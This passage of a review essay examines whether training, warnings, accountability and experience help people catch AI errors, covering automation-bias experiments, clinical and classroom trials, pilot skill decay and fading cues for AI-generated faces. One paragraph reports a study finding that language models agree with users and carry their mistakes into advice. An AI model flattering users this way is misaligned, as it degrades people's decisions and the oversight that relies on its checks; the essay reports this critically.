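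These results complicate Skitka's conclusion that people mainly fail to look. Some people look but take nothing in, much as Bainbridge warned that operators can write down readings without absorbing them. Requiring overseers to verify every output may therefore increase clicks without improving oversight. If a programmer has to open each file before approving a change, the log will record that she opened it, but not whether she would have noticed an error.

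### Accountability as an alternative

People who can catch an error may still need a reason to try. In another experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000 and which had 181 participants, those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This fits Skitka's experiment with 80 students, in which those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

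The evidence from professionals is weaker. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance, possibly because airline pilots already feel so responsible that the experimenters could add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they reanalyzed the data. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

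Unlike practice with failures, accountability does not require an organisation to know in advance how the system will fail. But the organisation has to hold people accountable for the right thing, because an overseer who is judged on how many outputs she processes has a reason to check less. None of these experiments directly compared accountability with training, so it is unclear which would achieve more for the same cost.

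### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" is right if it means that no known training eliminates the bias, but too strong if it means that training has no effect. Skitka's fullest briefing reduced commission errors among students, and practice with failures reduced errors of the kind that people had practised. Even after practice with missed alarms, though, about one student in six failed to respond to the next one. Plain instructions to verify and on-screen prompts had no measurable effect in either study that tried them.

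The size of the benefits is much harder to estimate. Bahner and colleagues' rates of 18% and 80% correspond to 2 of 11 students and 8 of 10. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few people, the true rates could plausibly range from 2% to 52% in the first group and from 44% to 97% in the second. Reichenbach and colleagues had a larger sample, but their main comparison is still based on 11 errors.

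Most of the positive results also come from students who had practised for a few hours and whose aid failed fairly often, on 3 of 14 faults in Bahner and colleagues' test. An overseer of a mature system might go months without seeing a failure, and by Moray's argument, checking less might then be reasonable. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real workplaces the effects of experience develop over months and years, while a laboratory has to compress them into hours.

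The simulators also made it unusually easy to check the aid. Students had readings that did not depend on it, and a careful comparison would normally show whether it was right. Training people to check more carefully should therefore also improve their d′ there. A radiologist, however, has only the same scan that the software analyzed, and a programmer may have to work out what the right code would be. Training them to check more carefully will not help if they still cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one when they do.

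## Trials of AI literacy training and warnings

Language models can fail in too many ways for a course to cover them all, so courses for users tend to teach general AI literacy, along with how to phrase requests and check answers. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether these courses, or simple warnings, help people catch more of a model's mistakes.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

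*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual medical resources.

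The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive the model's unaltered recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

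Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

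These averages cover all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the errors did not affect the doctors' work on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. Using the model was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to flawed recommendations, but not how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. To find out, researchers would have to choose at random which doctors take the course, then give all of them the same flawed recommendations.

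The trial also had no group that worked without AI. A doctor who spots a bad recommendation and ignores it must handle that case without help, so she will probably score lower than a colleague who received a good one. The 14-point loss therefore reflects both the harm done by bad advice and the absence of good advice, and Qazi and colleagues go too far in attributing all of it to automation bias.

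Good AI advice seems to help doctors a lot. In the same group's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors trained in using language models diagnosed cases either with a model or with conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case. If the cases in the two trials were about equally hard, which is uncertain, even the doctors given advice with planted errors in the later trial did better than they would have without AI.

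The researchers present the result of this earlier trial as a reason to teach doctors about AI. But again, both groups had been through the training, so the trial tested access to a model rather than the training itself. The gain in Pakistan was much larger than in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which physicians scored 76% with a model and 74% without. This difference doesn't show that the training helped, because Goh and colleagues' physicians did so well unaided that they had less to gain, and the two trials also differed in their doctors and cases.

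A study of medical students has the same gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. Because every student heard the lecture, the study can't show whether it made any difference.

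Qazi's group has since tested a way to help trained doctors while they work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings came from the average judgement of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

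This is a form of assisted oversight. The traffic light gave doctors evidence about which recommendations to doubt, which 20 hours of general training cannot provide. The traffic light will help only as long as the other models do not make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

### Lessons for school pupils

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a very short lesson. They randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year at Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. The control group read a brief general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group also read how the model works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. Their reading took about four minutes. Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, four of which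 were wrong.

Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right recommendations, compared with 19% in the control group, and this difference was statistically reliable.

The study had too few pupils to rule out that the lesson reduced over-reliance. Based on the published averages and their spread, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 13. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may respond differently to a language model than to the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments.

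Pupils who took longer over wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but pupils who took longer over right recommendations also rejected more of those. Extra time seems to have gone with a greater readiness to reject recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

Pupils rejected a wrong recommendation 69 times in total, but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases, even though its designers had intended it for children about five years younger.

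A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. These pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and the 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

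| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts could have been chance, so general suspicion probably does not explain the whole result. The workshop pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also tracked the quality of the prompt more closely. But their advantage in telling complete prompts from incomplete ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28) was not statistically reliable. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act on a problem once they had noticed it.

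The researchers could not assign pupils at random. Attendance depended on the class timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand, for example in how good they were at science. The analysis also leaves out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to be absent, leaving them out makes the workshop look more effective than it was.

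The task was also easier for pupils than Puppart and Aru's, because they could notice that a prompt left out half of the question without knowing any of the science. Rejecting a wrong puzzle solution in Puppart and Aru's study required finding a flaw in a fluent argument, which is closer to what overseers do.

Language models tend to agree with their users, which is a further problem for overseers who ask a model to help with checking. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* that people's mistakes spread into the AI's replies during a conversation, making both its advice and their final results worse. Teaching people about AI and how to prompt it made the AI less likely to repeat their wrong rankings, but did not stop their errors from spreading into its advice in other ways.

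### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to give, and it can work in a simple task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. They sorted images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system labelled the first 60 images. It got 10 of them wrong, always where one colour had a narrow majority of 60 to 40. Participants then sorted another 25 images without it.

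In the first experiment, 175 university students received different information about the AI. Those who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the images it had mislabelled. Students who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misclassified 20% of these images, and those who read nothing about its accuracy misclassified 29%.

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the difference between the group told about errors and the group told about accuracy was not statistically reliable. They showed only that students who read about the 20% error rate did better than uninformed students, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. The uninformed students estimated the system's error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%, but still followed its mistakes most often. Skitka's students had also relied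 too much on an aid whose reliability they underestimated.

The second experiment, with 198 adults, tested a more general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. People who read the warning misclassified 17% of the images that the AI had mislabelled, while those who did not read it misclassified about 30%. After the AI was switched off, the error rate on the same kind of image was about 14% with the warning and 28% without it, so the warning also reduced the bias that people carried over from working with the AI. It did not make them more likely to contradict the AI when it was right.

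In the third experiment, Vicente and Matute added a group that worked without AI throughout. The warning again gave some protection, but people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. This was partly because the task was so easy that the AI could add little. Switching off the AI would have helped these participants but hurt the doctors in Pakistan, who scored 27.5 points higher with a model than without one.

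Stronger warnings may do more harm than good. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified images with advice from an AI system, and the researchers made the advice worse as the session went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, even though some scepticism was warranted.

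### Whether professional experience protects

General lessons about AI might matter less if overseers are experts in the work itself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

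| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms. Moderately experienced radiologists did little better than inexperienced ones. If these figures carry over to real systems, even partial protection takes a long career to gain, and no course on AI can replace that experience. However, the system was wrong unusually often, and the radiologists had little time to learn that it was unreliable.

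The order of work also matters for experts. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians became more likely to defer to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

Experience did not help tutors in another experiment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. GPT-4 gave each of them advice that was right 80% of the time. When the advice was a label with no explanation, the tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels and the lay people 76%. But the tutors also rejected 21% of the right labels, compared with 13% for the lay people. Since four out of five labels were right, the tutors tended to lose more by rejecting right labels than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. Across all conditions, the tutors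 were right 71% of the time and the lay people 75%.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a tension between expertise and reliance on AI. A simpler explanation is that the tutors had no more expertise in this task than the lay people. Without AI, they judged 70% of the praise correctly and the lay people 71%, after both groups had studied the same short module on effective praise. Their average age was 22. The tutors probably differed in being more confident in their own judgement. An organisation that appoints overseers by job title could easily make the same mistake of assuming that people with the title are better at the task.

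In a much larger experiment, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether professionals correct an error that they can plainly see. The researchers sent 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's work with a mark of 5 out of 10, beside a list showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. Some teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and others saw an answer with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had.

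When the mark was too high, labelling it as the AI's made no reliable difference. When it was too low, teachers' corrected marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased this gap by 22%, based on a regression estimate of 0.3 points, though the raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or 14%. On either estimate, the AI label added much less to the error than the wrong mark itself, since teachers left a large error even when they thought they were correcting a colleague.

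The teachers did not make these errors for lack of task expertise, because the list practically gave them the answer. They also rated AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," she said. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she suggests that people take strictness as a sign of competence. Her team is developing a course that shows teachers when their judgement is likely to fail, because she thinks telling them that AI can be wrong is not enough.

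The experiment included only teachers, so it cannot show whether being a teacher helped. Each teacher also marked only one piece of work and had no chance to learn from mistakes.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

In the study by Goulas and colleagues, teachers who were confident with technology were among the least likely to correct a harsh AI mark, as were younger teachers and those with postgraduate degrees. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with technology makes people better overseers.

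Without AI, the least skilled people usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that this pattern disappears when people use ChatGPT. Users at every skill level overestimated their performance, and those with higher AI literacy did so more than novices. An overseer who overestimates how well she and the system are doing together sees less reason to check again or ask for a second opinion.

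This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not teach anyone AI literacy. People who know a lot about AI may have been more confident to begin with, so the finding does not show that courses cause overconfidence. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues that points the other way. In that study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely as those who said they were extremely familiar with it to choose the treatment an AI recommended. That is also a correlation, and agreeing with a recommendation is not necessarily a mistake.

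Questionnaires measure AI literacy poorly. Clerc and colleagues asked their pupils how well they understood AI tools and their limits, and how they monitored their own thinking. Neither set of answers predicted how the pupils behaved with the chatbot or how well they did. An organisation that evaluates a course by asking participants what they learned may therefore find out very little about how well they can oversee a system.

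### Distrust, discrimination and lasting change

A course can make people more distrustful of AI without making them better at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones. It can also improve that ability only temporarily. Reports on AI literacy often treat greater distrust, short-term improvement and lasting improvement as the same outcome.

Three of the studies recorded how often people went against both wrong and right outputs, which allows a rough estimate of d′ from their group averages. The estimates are comparable only within each study, because the tasks differed so much in difficulty. The table uses images with equally narrow majorities from Vicente and Matute's second experiment, and the condition without explanations from Chen and colleagues' study.

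| Study | Group | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | General introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| | Lesson on AI's limits | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Lay people | 24% | 13% | 0.4 |
| | Tutors | 34% | 21% | 0.4 |
| Vicente and Matute | No warning | 70% | 6% | 2.1 |
| | General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |

The Estonian lesson made pupils more distrustful without visibly improving their ability to tell good advice from bad. Their d′, which measures this ability, was lower than the control group's, though with 36 pupils that could be chance. The tutors were also more distrustful than the lay people and no better at telling good advice from bad. Only the warning about the tissue images seems to have improved this ability. With those images, as in the simulators, anyone who looked carefully could recognise an error,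 whereas the pupils' own attempts at the puzzles showed that they often could not recognise errors in the advice.

Most of the other studies cannot show whether participants got better at telling right AI output from wrong or just became more distrustful of all of it. Goulas and colleagues gave teachers only wrong marks, so we cannot know how often they would have changed a correct one. Qazi and colleagues measured doctors' accuracy with both sound and flawed advice, but had no untrained doctors for comparison. Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ for the prompts pupils sent, but not for the answers they received.

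There is even less evidence that the changes last. The longest gap between a lesson and a test in any of these trials was two days, in the French school. Vicente and Matute found that their warning still had an effect after the AI was removed, but the whole session took about 14 minutes.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for longer, although it did not test AI literacy training. Participants judged misinformation over four weeks, with and without help from a chatbot. They were much more accurate with its help, but when they judged new items alone after talking to it, their accuracy declined steadily from the first session to the last.

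## How long training lasts

Training loses value in two ways. People forget what they learned (F in the inequality), and the system changes until some of what they learned is no longer true (S). These losses need different remedies, because practice can restore a forgotten skill but won't help an overseer who is looking for errors the system has stopped making.

### How fast skills fade

To measure forgetting, psychologists train people, leave them without practice for days or months, and test them again. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published an influential meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations (d = −1.4) after more than a year without use.

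This d is Cohen's d, the change in the average score measured in standard deviations. It is different from d′. At −1.4, the average person does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished the training. Whether that person is still competent depends on how far their skill originally exceeded the minimum needed. Someone who barely passed may fail after a much smaller loss.

The figure for more than a year comes from only three data points and is −1.27 in Tatel's table of the results. Losses also did not grow steadily with time. They averaged about one standard deviation after gaps of one to seven days but only 0.65 after one to three months, probably because the studies with short gaps used different tasks.

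Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost more skill at cognitive tasks than at physical ones. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis by Wang, likewise linked greater cognitive demands to greater loss. This is a problem for overseers, whose work consists mostly of judging.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) drew on much more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It covered only skills with a physical component, such as resuscitating a patient. Average scores fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and on measures that combined the two. People had lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures.

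Tatel's dissertation, which found the same monthly rates in nearly the same data, gives the expected loss in standard deviations:

| Loss after a gap of | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Speed and accuracy combined | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

Six months after training, the average person would be less accurate than about 76% of newly trained people, and after a year, less accurate than about 88%. The figures for two years are the least certain, because only 14 of the 493 gaps between training and test in Tatel's main dataset were longer than a year. Time since training explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% of the variation in speed results. The table therefore shows an average over very different skills, and any one of them may fade much faster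 or slower.

The newer work shows that people lose less within days than the older work suggested. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only studies of physical skills from the same period, the loss of accuracy within a week was 0.13 standard deviations instead of about 1. He suggests that the older figure was higher partly because the 1998 analysis included artificial tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables. In the full dataset, people also kept their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and they seemed to retain complex tasks better than simple ones.

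Even so, the table may understate the losses. Many studies average several attempts at the retest, which hides how badly the first one went because people relearn as they go. An overseer may get only one attempt. In Bahner and colleagues' life-support simulator, for example, practice with missed alarms made a difference mainly the first time the alarm failed.

None of these figures measures how quickly people lose oversight skills. Tatel left out visual search and recognition tests, which are closer to what a radiologist does when she checks a scan. An overseer also uses some of her skills every day. She is most likely to lose the ability to recognise errors, because a good system makes few errors for her to practise on.

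### What airline pilots kept and lost

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both physical and cognitive skills in 16 airline pilots. The pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched on or off. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

Only two of the pilots said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which control inputs to make. Even so, their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact. On arrival and approach, the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between flying with and without these aids. The pilots had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. Flying by hand with the flight director on, they strayed from the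 assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight computer. All but one could still tune the equipment, and all but one could still fly to the beacon. But seven were at least two nautical miles off the point for breaking off the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without a significant error. The others went wrong when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

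The researchers also secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made three instruments or systems fail. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many did not follow this up. When the altimeter failed, five pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five drifted from their assigned altitude. Only nine of the 16 pilots correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 pilots worked out the problem, but 15 also came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

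The skills the pilots needed to fly the aircraft themselves had held up best, and those they needed to supervise a machine flying it had held up worst. A pilot who has lost track of the aircraft's position can't tell whether the flight computer is taking it to the right place. A programmer who no longer knows what her coding agent has changed has the same problem. An overseer also has to work out which source of information to believe when two disagree, as a radiologist must when the software highlights something that looks normal to her. Practice at the controls would do little to maintain the skills of supervision.

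Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that the pilots had ever been better. All 16 said they had trained extensively with radio beacons early in their careers, but some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found stronger evidence of loss in a 1971 study. They trained pilots to proficiency, had them stop flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skills, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

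Casner and colleagues think pilots might keep their cognitive skills by actively following what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Inattentive supervision may have worn down these pilots' skills, or they may have been less attentive that day, which would hurt their performance even if they had lost no skill.

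### When to refresh a skill

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as Swift and other early researchers did. In an experiment that Tatel describes, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for more than two years and then retrained over 11 days. But Tatel also cites work on military tasks in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the skills people had lost.

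If relearning is quick, refresher training can be short, but it has to happen before the overseer needs the skill. An organisation can wait longer if it can tolerate more loss of skill. By Tatel's averages, accuracy falls by half a standard deviation in about three months and by a full standard deviation in nine to twelve months. For an overseer who was barely good enough when she finished training, even three months may be too long.

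Aviation rules limit how long pilots can go without practice, and the limit depends on the skill. Pilots are allowed to fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as they carry no passengers. They can go only six months before they lose the right to fly by instruments, which demands more thinking. Casner and colleagues think studies like Mengelkoch's influenced these rules.

However, retention varies too widely for averages to be a good basis for a fixed refresher schedule. In one study cited by Tatel, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it. Boet and colleagues, cited by Casner's group, reported that people retained a complex medical procedure for at least a year after a single simulator session. An organisation will have to test its own overseers to know when they need a refresher.

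Regular tests may also slow the loss of skill. In Tatel's data, accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, but the decline was about 0.06 a month slower when people had occasional chances to use the skill, including earlier tests. However, the studies being compared also differed in other ways, and speed showed no such benefit. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in an overseer's normal work as a basis for paying her. Those errors could also test her skill and give her practice.

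Refreshers also have to cover the kinds of failure people may face. Seven of Casner's pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings during their airline's recurrent training, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other nine. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit, but the explanation fits the simulator experiments, in which people became more careful only about the kinds of failure they had practised.

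### When lessons go out of date

An overseer who remembers her training perfectly can still misjudge a new AI system, because it may not show the signs of error she learned to look for. Studies of AI-generated faces are a useful way to examine this problem, since image generators change quickly and researchers know which faces are fake. Spotting a fake face is different from checking a diagnosis or a program, but in each case people learn signs that something is wrong.

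Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, gave people about five minutes of training. They were told about flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that meets the face oddly, then practised on ten faces with feedback. Participants then judged real faces and fakes from StyleGAN3, a 2021 generator. Ordinary participants had a d′ of −0.49 without training and −0.07 with it, so training only brought them up to chance. (A negative d′ means they called fake faces real more often than they called real faces real.) Among "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it.

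Because d′ improved, the training did more than make people suspicious. But it relied on visible flaws, and Gray and colleagues expect its effect to shrink as generators improve. They cite research on a type of passport fraud in which criminals blend two people's faces into one photograph. Training helped people spot these photographs when the blending had left obvious marks, such as blurred hair. In another study, researchers removed those marks and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, and the training had no effect.

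*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports how often different signs appear in faces from five generators. The table shows four of the generators. The figures for glasses and earrings are shares of only the faces that wear them.

| Sign of a fake | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right sides of glasses don't match | Over 50% | Over 50% | None | None |
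| Earrings don't match | Over 50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | None |
| Odd patterns in the skin | 1–20% | Over 50% | Over 50% | None |
| Hair merges with skin | 20–50% | Over 50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Face looks too perfect | None | None | Over 50% | Over 50% |

Someone who learned in 2021 to look for mismatched glasses and earrings would find neither in a face from GPT-5, and might even take their absence as evidence that the face was real. Yet before any training, people judged single faces correctly about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, and 75% to 82% of the time when they came from GPT-5, probably because the too-perfect look of GPT-5's faces is easy to notice. A new system can therefore make old lessons useless without making the overseer's task harder, provided that someone teaches her the new signs.

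Guo and colleagues then trained 524 people with either a general course covering all five generators or a shorter course on one. They tested each person on faces from one generator, and people who took a short course were tested on the generator it covered. For StyleGAN2, both courses raised accuracy on single faces by 10 or 11 percentage points. For GPT-5, the short course raised it from 82% to 94%, while the general course left it at about 75%. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the short course raised it from 89% to 97%, but the general course lowered it from 88% to 81% because people mistook more real faces for fakes.

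This creates a dilemma for anyone who designs training for overseers. The general course did little or no good for the two newest generators, even though it included their telltale signs. The specific courses worked better, but an update is more likely to make them obsolete, whereas general principles should stay true for longer. In the inequality, the specific courses increase both T and S.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test without repeating the training. Their accuracy had not fallen reliably for any combination of course, generator and type of test, and they did about as well on new faces as on ones they had seen before. This suggests that people may retain a few memorable visual signs better than pilots retain their skill at navigation. But about a third of the original participants did not return, and the groups were too small to rule out moderate losses.

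The follow-up also used the same generator as each person's original test, so it measured how much people had forgotten, not whether their training still worked on newer generators. A search found no studies that trained people on an older generator's faces, text or speech and then tested them on a newer one's. Nobody seems to know how much of the benefit of this kind of training remains when the system changes.

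The closest evidence for people is about detecting AI-written text, and it concerns experience rather than training. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked five people who often wrote with language models to pick out AI-written articles. During the study, OpenAI released o1, a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and the researchers added articles by its more powerful version, o1-pro. Four of the five people still caught at least 90% of them. The fifth had caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, an older model, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when these were also written to sound human. According to Russell and colleagues, this person relied too much on how informal the writing was.

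Another of the five looked mainly for words that AI overuses, but had never used Anthropic's Claude and didn't know which words it overuses. This person's detection rate fell from 97% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 80% for Claude, and the share of human-written articles they wrongly labelled as AI rose from zero to 30%.

People who rely on several signs probably cope better when one of them disappears. Combining several people's judgements also helps, since the majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles in the study. But a good group result can hide one member's outdated knowledge, which matters if that person normally works alone.

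Software trained on old examples has the same problem. *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) tested automatic detectors on 8,807 faces from eight recent generators. Every detector trained only on older fakes caught fewer than half of the new ones on average. The researchers' own detector adapted well after training on a small number of new examples. An organisation that gives its overseers automatic checkers may therefore have to update the checkers as well as retrain the overseers.

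Refreshers that repeat the original course do not fix outdated lessons. Suppose an overseer remembers 80% of what she learned, and 60% of it is still true of the current system. If forgetting and obsolescence affect different lessons at random, she can use 48% of her training. Repeating the course would raise that to 60% at most, and would also remind her of lessons that are now false. For a programmer whose agent changes every few months, it makes more sense to schedule new training after each major update than at fixed intervals. A pilot whose aircraft changes little mainly needs a refresher before the skill fades.

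New training can be short for the trainee. Each of Guo and colleagues' courses covered one generator and consisted of a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. But the researchers first had to inspect 1,000 real and fake faces to find out what to teach. By the time their study appeared in October 2026, the newest system it covered, GPT-5, was more than a year old.

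## Whether working with AI weakens or builds the skill to check it

People who work with AI rarely stop practising altogether. A doctor may still examine every patient while software points out what she might have missed. This help could make her careless or teach her to notice more. If an overseer learns more from the system than she loses through disuse, U in the inequality is negative, and working with AI helps her keep up. Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals record how often each doctor finds something.

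### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the large bowel to look for cancers and adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen as she works. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average. After the introduction, the software was on or off depending on the date, so they still did many examinations without it.

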